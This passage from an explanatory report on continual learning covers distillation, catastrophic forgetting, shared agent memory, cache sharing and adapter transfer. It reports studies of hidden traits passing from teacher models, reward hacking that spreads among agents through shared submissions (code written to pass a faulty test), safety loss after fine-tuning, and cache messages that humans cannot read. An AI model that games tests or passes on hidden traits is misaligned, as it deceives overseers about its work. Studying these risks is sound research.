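where $\eta$ is the step size. The result can't be negative, so whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's change. A student with other starting weights has a different $J$, and the guarantee disappears. The argument covers only very small steps and doesn't predict which traits will pass or how strongly.

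Later results conflict on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on adapter size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of the test differed from those in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found it only with adapters or similarly restricted training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it in a small model while training all the weights. They also found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% did,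 typically by 0.8 points.

Skills and more complex habits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters with 95.2% accuracy and had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained on lists of numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

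On-policy distillation is no safer than training on the teacher's answers, even though the student never sees text the teacher wrote. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that it passed on misalignment more strongly. In *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), two versions of a Qwen model each trained a copy of another company's model by scoring its answers to ordinary knowledge questions. One teacher had learned to accept risks to people to achieve its objective, and the other had learned to avoid them. After training, the first teacher's student avoided the harmful option in 33.4% of test scenarios, and the second teacher's student did so in 42.5%.

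Distilling twelve specialists that share a base model, using each one's full probabilities, comes close to the conditions in which these traits pass most easily. A mathematics specialist that has learned to cheat on its tests could pass the habit on through ordinary algebra, and filtering the algebra wouldn't reveal it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing students trained on different datasets from the same teacher. The students learn different things about each task, but a hidden trait changes their weights in nearly the same way, so researchers can find and block that change without knowing what the trait is. Further training can also help, but it didn't completely remove the first teacher's influence in Tang and Yen's tests. A developer would therefore do well to test how each specialist behaves outside its own subject before using it as a teacher.

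## Why new learning damages old learning in a shared set of weights

In the last ten updates of Liang and colleagues' distillation, the student improved at general reasoning and got slightly worse at business understanding. Other networks have forgotten far more. When researchers taught a language model 1,000 trivia facts by ordinary fine-tuning, its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89%. A shared model that keeps learning from its copies' work would have to avoid catastrophic forgetting on this scale.

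### Two lessons and two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the cause. Its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. It has already learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, using $w_1=w_2=1$. Now it has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The losses for the two lessons are

$$L_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2,\qquad L_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12(w_1-3)^2$$

Training on the new lesson reduces only $L_{\text{new}}$. It raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1, so the model outputs 4 for the old input instead of 2.

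The model could fit both lessons, since both losses are zero at $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-1$, and training on the two lessons together finds those values. Training on the new lesson alone doesn't, because $L_{\text{new}}$ doesn't depend on $w_2$, so its gradient doesn't lower $w_2$. In a large network, each weight contributes to many abilities, and the loss on new data measures only the abilities that the new data uses.

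Loss of plasticity is a different fault from forgetting. A network that has trained on many tasks becomes worse at learning anything new. One cause is "dead" units. Many networks use units that output $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. If training pushes $z$ well below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so training stops changing them. Researchers detect forgetting by retesting a network on old tasks, but to detect loss of plasticity they train it on a new task and compare it with a fresh network trained on the same task.

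Preventing forgetting can also make learning harder, even if the network is undamaged. Freezing every weight, for example, would prevent all forgetting and all learning. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and plasticity.

### Words missing from the new data

Language models can forget words that the new data never mentions. At each position in a text, training makes the correct next token more likely and every other token less likely. Each token $v$ has its own weights in the last layer, its output embedding $u_v$, and the gradient for them is

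$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v}=(p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y])\,h$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, $y$ is the correct token, $h$ is the network's summary of the text so far, and the bold term is 1 if $v$ is correct and 0 otherwise. If a token never appears in the new data, the bracket is always positive, so every step makes the token less likely. The gradient is tiny, but Adam, the usual rule for turning gradients into weight changes, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a small but steady gradient can produce a full-sized step. An AI accountant that trains on English invoices might lose some of its Korean this way.

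Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of several models and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. Changing one line of the training rule removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, and the models learned the new material just as well. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5%. The rule change is meant for new data that leaves out much of the vocabulary, so it would probably help less if the firm's new payroll rules used the same words as the old ones.

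### A thousand trivia facts

The 89% drop comes from *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025). They turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and taught them to a model with 1.3 billion weights one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. Full fine-tuning lowered its score by 89%, LoRA by 71%, and their own method by 11%.

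The method replaces part of one of the network's 22 layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold 1,024 trainable numbers. For each token, the layer runs four lookups and reads the 32 best-matching slots for each one. Most slots therefore have no effect on a given token, so training can change a slot without affecting text that doesn't use it.

Adding a third weight, $w_3$, to the two-weight model shows why this helps. Only the new lesson uses $w_3$, so the old input becomes (1, 1, 0) and the new one (1, 0, 1). The added weight starts at 0. Ordinary training raises $w_1$ and $w_3$ by 1 each, which spoils the old answer. Raising only $w_3$, by 2, fits the new lesson and leaves the old answer unchanged.

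Lin and colleagues needed a way to find weights like $w_3$. A new fact also reads slots that help with grammar or other general purposes, and changing those would do widespread damage. They borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\ln\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1}$$

The first factor is slot $i$'s share of all the reads in the current batch. In the second, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and $|B_i|$ is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot $i$. A slot read in every ordinary batch scores zero, however often the model reads it for the new fact. A slot that gets 0.1% of the reads for the new fact and is read in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.001 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.0046. At each step, the researchers trained the 500 slots with the highest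 scores, 0.05% of the table, and froze everything else.

The model forgot more when training changed every slot it read for a batch, or when training changed the 500 most-read slots without checking them against ordinary text. Some facts required changing very few slots, and 25 were enough to teach the model the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*.

The comparison with LoRA is less clear-cut than the figures of 71% and 11% make it look, because the researchers used a version of Adam for full fine-tuning and LoRA but plain gradient descent for the sparse method. When LoRA also used plain gradient descent, the NaturalQuestions score in its best run fell roughly 36%, from about 0.14 to 0.09. But LoRA then learned less, scoring 0.58 on trivia, while the sparse method scored above 0.7. The sparse method also forgot less than the others when all three used Adam, so its advantage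 is probably real. The small model knew few of the NaturalQuestions answers even before this training, when it scored about 0.14 out of 1.

A developer can't apply the method directly to an ordinary model, which has no memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been trained, and again reports rapid learning with little forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested the method only on learning facts, which a firm could keep in written notes instead. They hope it will extend to skills such as coding, where notes are less useful.

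### Rehearsing old data

The most common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks one after another. Two of the three algorithms lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as training switched to diagonal spaces. The third, which stores past attempts and keeps training on them, retained the skill as long as it still had enough of the old attempts.

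Replaying even a small sample of old training data can reduce forgetting. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes a network that predicts the airflow around cars. The researchers trained it on 31 designs of a new kind, then tested it on designs like its original ones. Compared with no replay, replaying a tenth of the original training cases cut the errors on those designs by 16% to 21%, replaying half cut them by 30% to 35%, and replaying all of the cases cut them by 36% to 42%. How many cases the researchers kept mattered more than how they chose them.

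A model can also forget how to solve problems it solved earlier in the same run of reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replaying saved successful attempts raised most scores, in one case by 28 percentage points. The 96 phone-packing robots trained from a similar store of successful attempts.

Replay requires somebody to have kept the old data. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) note in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* that manufacturers often can't store it because of its volume, rules about its use or the limits of their systems. Their method, ReCL, instead reconstructs old examples from the model's weights. Long training tends to bring a classifier to weights that depend mainly on the examples closest to the boundaries between categories, so a program can search for examples that would account for those weights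 and mix them into the new training. ReCL improved results on standard image collections and on data from the engineering company Bosch, including high-volume machining records used to predict when machines need maintenance. Its success suggests that deleting a customer's records may not completely remove them from a model trained on them.

### Protecting the important weights

Another approach needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

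$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(w_k-w_k^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_k$ measures how strongly a small change in weight $k$ would alter the model's old answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017.

In the two-weight example, $F_1=F_2=1$. With $\lambda=1$, training stops at $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$, and both answers are wrong by 1. The penalty can't lead to the perfect solution, $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-1$, because it treats each weight separately and doesn't account for a fall in $w_2$ cancelling a rise in $w_1$. A table with an entry for every pair of weights would solve this, but for a trillion weights it would have 10²⁴ entries.

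Calculating even one importance value per weight takes a lot of computation for a large model. To reduce this, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, assume that the weights that changed most during earlier tasks are the important ones, and penalise further changes to them. This reduced forgetting in text-and-image models of three sizes.

### Learning from the model's own answers

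Several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on written examples. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this is because a model learning from its own attempts tends to find a solution close to what it already does. They call this "RL's Razor".

Luo and colleagues argue that some earlier tests of forgetting under reinforcement learning were too easy, because they used data two to seven years older than the model, which had probably trained on similar material. They used five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. Switching to reinforcement learning therefore isn't enough to prevent forgetting, though it may still cause less than other training does.

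Many reinforcement learning methods already include a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. But they measure the distance on questions from the new task. Luo and colleagues prove that what limits forgetting is the distance on the old task:

$$|\text{change in old score}|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the earlier and current versions on the old task. An AI accountant could stay close to its earlier version on every invoice and still change a lot on payroll tax. The bound is very loose. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, $D_{\text{old}}$ would have to be below 0.00001 to guarantee that the score drops by no more than five percentage points.

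Self-distillation also lets a model learn from its own answers. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a new fact in its context. Another copy, the student, lacks the fact and trains to match the teacher's probabilities. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, they asked the model about the first nineteen.

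| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| One statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Self-distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Self-distillation on answers the student wrote | 27% to 31% |
| Direct training on 24 varied examples | 46% |

Distillation worked better when the student wrote the answers, but direct training on varied examples worked better still. Even then, the model answered no more than half of the questions correctly.

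The way the model learned later facts strongly affected how accurately it answered questions about earlier ones. In a separate test, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. It answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly if it learned the later facts from repeated statements, and 44% to 48% if it learned them from varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

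The model retained some trace of the facts it had forgotten. Learning a fact makes the model assign a higher probability to a sentence that states it. When the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but now failed every question about it, typically 69% of that increase remained. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to use information that is still in the weights.

### Fast and slow weights

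Google's Nested Learning gives a network some weights that adjust immediately to new information and others that change slowly and preserve older learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, HOPE, a model of this kind, beat standard language models on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't show whether it could pick up new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

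### Fifty accountants and one set of weights

Sharing makes forgetting worse because lessons arrive faster. Suppose each of the fifty AI accountants sends the shared model one fact a day, and the firm trains on each fact as it arrives. O'Neill and colleagues' model lost more than half of its usable knowledge of earlier facts after twenty lessons, and the firm's model would receive that many in less than half a day. One accountant's badly prepared lesson could also damage what the other forty-nine had taught.

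Lin and colleagues' method would help only partly. It protects the slots that ordinary text uses, but it doesn't update the list of protected slots as the model learns, so a new lesson can overwrite slots that hold a recent one. If each lesson changed 500 slots and none overlapped, fifty lessons a day would use up the million slots in forty days. Some facts need far fewer slots, so the million could last longer, and protecting the slots that hold recent lessons might also help.

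Some lessons also contradict each other. One firm's limit for expensing equipment may be $2,000 and another's $5,000. If both firms ask about the limit in the same words, no set of weights can answer both correctly unless the context identifies the firm. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tests a similar problem, in which the same requests return after prices and computing capacity have changed, so the wording of a request doesn't show which period it belongs to.

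New learning may damage behaviour that nobody was checking, such as safety. *LiT* (2026) reports that learning eight tasks in sequence with LoRA raised one model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 18% to 67%, and another's from 9% to 52%. *LiT*'s training method preserved safe behaviour better in 23 of 24 comparisons.

### The price of retraining on everything

Training on all the old and new data together avoids forgetting caused by the order of lessons, as it does in the two-weight example. It also lets a developer leave out a lesson that proved wrong, or the data of a customer who has withdrawn permission.

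But a full training run like DeepSeek-V3's takes nearly two months and costs millions of dollars, and the cost grows as experience accumulates. If each month brings the same amount of new data, retraining on everything every month means processing 78 months' worth of data in the first year, compared with 12 when training only on new data. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, calls repeated retraining from scratch unsustainable.

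Developers therefore often continue from the existing weights. Cursor did this with Composer every five hours, and the robot fleets that learned several tasks mixed old data into each round. In *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025), replay matched full retraining on several engineering problems and took nearly half the time. A firm could collect its accountants' lessons for a week, shuffle them with a sample of older work, train on the mixture and test the result before releasing it. The finance director's rule could take a week or more to reach the other forty-nine instances through the weights, though a written note could reach them the same day.

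## Sharing written memories between agents, and how much they help

All fifty AI accountants can read a note as soon as somebody saves it. Saving a note doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting. Several companies now sell shared memory for agents, and researchers have begun to measure how much agents learn from it.

### Notes for a whole team

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents built on its Claude models. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that the notes are ordinary files, and agents read and edit them with the same commands they use for other work. Several agents can share a store and have different permissions. The firm could let every accountant read the accounting rules without being able to change them, and give each one a private store for notes on its own suppliers. A log records which agent and session each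 note came from, and developers can restore an earlier version.

Agents write these notes in the middle of other work, without seeing what their colleagues are doing. Over many sessions a store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a clean-up job called "dreaming", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the procedure:

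1. A developer chooses a memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions.
2. Claude checks the notes against the transcripts and looks for patterns across sessions.
3. It writes a new store, in which it merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new lessons.
4. The developer gives the new store to the agents or discards it. The old store stays as it was.

A dream takes from a few minutes to a few hours, and the feature is still a research preview. Dreaming can find patterns that no single agent could. If twelve of the accountants had each struggled once with the same supplier's credit notes, each would have recorded a one-off problem, but the twelve transcripts together would show that it recurs.

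Three of Anthropic's customers report large gains. The Japanese company Rakuten says that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, says it made verification 30% faster. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the legal AI company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming. None of the three gives a starting rate, so Harvey's sixfold rise could be from 1% to 6% of tasks or from 15% to 90%. Vendors also tend to publish their happiest customers' results.

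### Wrong notes and lost notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Anthropic studied this problem partly with the video game *Pokémon Red*. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, filled 413 files with battles, items and conversations in 10,000 steps, then spent much of its effort searching them. It won one of the game's eight badges. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are also better players, so better notes explain only part of the difference.

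*Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of notes on the product and the research behind it, describes another *Pokémon* experiment. Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, so it kept falling off the same ledge. A dream checked the note against the transcript and corrected it. The run with the corrected note reached the next city after 1,935 actions, while the runs with the wrong note and with no memory never got past the mountain.

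Agents can also lose facts when several of them write to one file at once. In a shared file of contract provisions, only 41 of 57 facts survived. A dream given the purpose of the notes then changed the instructions for writing them, so that each contract had its own page and agents quoted its terms exactly. With the new instructions, all 57 facts survived.

Anthropic also had agents turn about 350,000 internal company files into a wiki of 222 linked pages. Agents that could use both the wiki and a search tool met 61% of the grading criteria, compared with 53% for agents with search alone, and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The test had only 25 questions, according to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). On another task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference.

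A dream can also promote a note into the text that every session loads when it starts. Anthropic urges caution with this because a mistake in a promoted note reaches every agent. If a dream misread the finance director's limit as $20,000, all fifty accountants would make the same error the next morning.

### Passing internal state instead of text

Instances of the same model can also share their working state without turning it into words. For each token it reads, a language model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value holds the information they use. These stored numbers are called the KV cache, and they also let one server take over a half-finished audit from another. *Agent Primitives* describes joining one agent's cache to another's, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that the receiver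 can continue as if it had read the sender's context itself. No information is lost by putting the state into words, and the sender doesn't have to write a message one token at a time.

The disadvantage of sending a cache is that it is much larger than the text it represents. A small model with 32 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a thousand tokens takes up about 131 megabytes, while their text takes up about four kilobytes. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) introduced a way to send only the parts of the cache relevant to the receiver's question, which shrank messages by a factor of 2 to more than 100. On questions that require facts from many documents, accuracy was 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points higher than with text messages, and agents finished 1.3 to 8 times as fast.

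According to *Agent Primitives* (2026), agents can share caches directly only if they have the same weights and encode word order the same way. Different models need a translator between their caches. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small one in *Latent Cache Flow*, and in early experiments it passed information 8.5 times faster than text. However, a person can't read a cache. The finance director could correct a wrong note, but would have no practical way to find the same mistake among a cache's millions of numbers.

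### Testing whether agents learn from experience

A good score on a task doesn't show that an agent learned anything on the way, because it may have been able to do the task from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same problems. In one run it kept its experience from earlier problems, and in the other it started afresh each time. Their measure of learning is

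$$\text{gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience produced.

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1-q/15$ and a wrong answer scores nothing, so an agent that remembers how the database works can score higher. After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new column gives updated electronics prices, but the old column remains,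 so an agent that relies on its old notes will get a plausible but outdated price.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best on this task. It averaged 0.55 per question with experience and 0.21 without, a gain of 44%. No system could reach 100%, since that would mean answering even the first question without looking at the database.

Asawa and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the entire history in the model's context. With a notepad, the agent keeps its own notes and sees them at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and revises it after every problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and condense it as it grows. The table gives the average gain across all six domains.

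| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% |

Keeping the full history gave the largest gain of any system. ACE's result was 8.6%, compared with 20.1% for full history on the same model, and ACE cost over three times as much to run. Mem0 matched full history at about the same cost, so automatic memory isn't always worse.

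Results differ greatly between domains. This table breaks down the two Sonnet 4.6 averages, using the total rewards that Asawa and colleagues published.

| Domain | What the agent could learn | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% | 23% |
| Fixing software bugs | Where each project keeps its code and tests | 23% | 8% |
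| Disease forecasting | How patients' traits affect survival | 7% | 16% |
| Database questions | How the database stores its data | 25% | 11% |
| Poker | The opponents' fixed habits | 3% | −25% |
| Sales forecasting | Growth rates by product and city | 71% | 75% |

Poker accounts for more than half of the notepad's overall shortfall. The notepad agent won far less when it kept notes on its opponents than when it treated each hand as its first. The notes gave it a higher gain in disease forecasting, but even with that improvement its forecasts were the worst of all twelve systems.

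Some failures came from agents reading too much into recent feedback. In sales forecasting, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. In the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year. In disease forecasting, an agent had useful evidence from earlier studies in its notes but decided it didn't apply, and submitted the same three survival rates for 28 different groups of patients.

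### Newer models and longer jobs

In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same twelve systems, none of them newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Its averages differed slightly from the published ones. Claude Code tied with full history on Sonnet 4.6 at 24.1%, and Mem0 scored 22.4% against 18.9% for full history on GPT-5.4. The top scores are therefore too close to show which method is best.

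Anthropic has tested newer models on the database task. According to 杨, Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 5 was the first to check its guesses and write down the rules that held up, along with past answers and warnings about traps. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 improved markedly with memory. So part of the notepad's poor results probably comes from how well the models wrote notes, rather than from a fixed limit on what notes can do.

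Experience seems to help most with speed. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and the other started from scratch. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced versions' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and the experienced version was still ahead for only two of the five agents. The researchers also gave agents relevant notes, shuffled notes or no notes. Relevant notes changed where the agents began and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result.

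*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on longer jobs written by more than 50 professionals. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, such as successive assignments for the same client, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. Across 17 systems, the second try typically added 5.3 percentage points.

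These scores make the agents look worse than they are because one failure ends a task. The best system cleared 286 levels and failed 92, so it passed about three-quarters of the levels it attempted. The exam also mainly compares agents with and without feedback, not with and without memory, so an agent that fails the fourth level might have forgotten something from the second or might just have found the fourth level hard.

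### The saxophone argument

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that notes will never be enough for an AI to do a whole job as well as a person. He imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never played. The first tries for one session and writes down what she learned, and each later student reads the notes, tries, and adds more. However many students there are, none will play well on the first attempt, because the skill has to build up in the player's own brain. Patel expects the same to be true of much of what AIs will need to learn at work.

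This is Polanyi's point about the bicycle, applied to software. But the comparison may understate what language models can do. A saxophonist has to train muscles and breath, which reading can't do, whereas much office work is producing text, and a model can start imitating examples as soon as they are in its context. The history can also include every attempt, result and correction, which is far more than a student's notes contain. If models can use such a record well, longer contexts and better notes may be enough for many jobs.

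The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Keeping the full history gave the largest gain in Asawa and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the history retains some of what notes leave out, and that a model can use it without changing its weights. But even this system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers didn't test any system that learns by updating its weights, so nobody knows whether one would have done better on the same problems. Their tasks were also only tens of problems long in most domains, whereas Patel is thinking of months on the job.

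Sharing makes the full-history approach much harder. Suppose each AI accountant produces 100,000 tokens of records a day. A context of a million tokens could hold ten days of one accountant's work, but only a fifth of a day's work by all fifty. The firm would have to condense the rest, and condensing loses information. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a finding by Zahn and Chana that compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it, along with some rules about how the agent should behave, without any warning that the rules were gone.

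That loss is avoidable for facts and rules, such as the $2,000 limit, because a short note can hold everything that matters. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that are hard to write down, like spotting a fraudulent invoice. A search tool could fetch similar past invoices when a suspicious one arrives, but the accountant would first have to notice that it was suspicious.

### How cheating spreads

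Agents that learn from each other's work can also pick up bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

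Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 that could read each other's previous submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to read, mainly because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. To isolate the effect of seeing a cheat, Vaid gave agents prepared records. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated without seeing an accepted cheat and 96% did after seeing one. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all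 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so sharing work does not inevitably lead to cheating.

Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped agents from copying them. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy a cheat because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

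Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. In the first round after its cheat appeared, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour the rate was 44%, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. But warnings worked much less well when the cheat was marked accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents who saw such a cheat still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% of those who saw a cheat with no label.

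The most encouraging result for shared memory is that written notes left out most of a bad habit. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Notes might also leave out most of a useful skill.

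A dream could undo that protection, because it works from full transcripts as well as notes and is meant partly to find methods that many agents have settled on. Suppose an automatic check accepts any set of books that balances. One AI accountant makes its books balance by inventing a "rounding adjustment", and others copy it. A dream might then find the adjustment in thirty transcripts and recommend it to all fifty accountants. Vaid didn't test this and lists the effect of cheats that pass the check in shared memory as an open question.

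The firm could limit the damage by having somebody review each dream before the accountants use it and by using the log to trace bad notes to their source. Correcting the record may not be enough, because copying fell only from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. Deleting the cheat would remove both the method and the evidence that it was accepted, but Vaid has not yet tested whether that stops the spread.

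## Moving a learned skill to a different or newer model

Any language model can read a note in a memory store, but an adapter works only with the base model it was made for. So when a better base model comes out, a firm that has fine-tuned its AI accountant must either stay with the old model or find a way to move what the accountant has learned.

App developers who used Apple's on-device language model had this problem with each new version. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* says that each version of the training toolkit matched a particular range of operating systems, and that developers had to train an adapter for each one. The last toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of the operating systems, and a reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that Apple no longer supports adapters from that version on.

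The obvious way to move an adapter to a new base model is to retrain it. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about four GPU-hours per adapter, so a company with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 GPU-hours for every new base model. At $2 an hour that is $16,000, which many companies could afford. A bigger obstacle is that the company may no longer have the training data.

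### Why an adapter fits only one base model

An adapter adds a correction, $B(Ax)$, to a layer's output, where $x$ is the list of numbers that reaches the layer. Training fits $A$ to the numbers that one base model produces. Suppose that in the old accountant model $x$ has two entries, the first large for cheap equipment and the second large for foreign currency. An adapter with $A=(1,0)$ uses only the first entry, and $B$ turns it into a correction that makes the word "expense" more likely. If a new base model has the same two entries in the opposite order, the adapter will make "expense" more likely for invoices in foreign currency and ignore cheap equipment.

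Even a modest update to the base model can make existing adapters less accurate. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags a particular person would give a film. Moving the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a retrained version with the same architecture lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 51.6%, and accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 people. The old adapters still did better than an adapter with no personal training, which scored 44.5%.

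The next generation, Qwen3.5-4B, has 32 layers instead of 36, and three-quarters of them use a different kind of attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, so an adapter for the old model can't load onto it.

### Adding the old weight change to the new model

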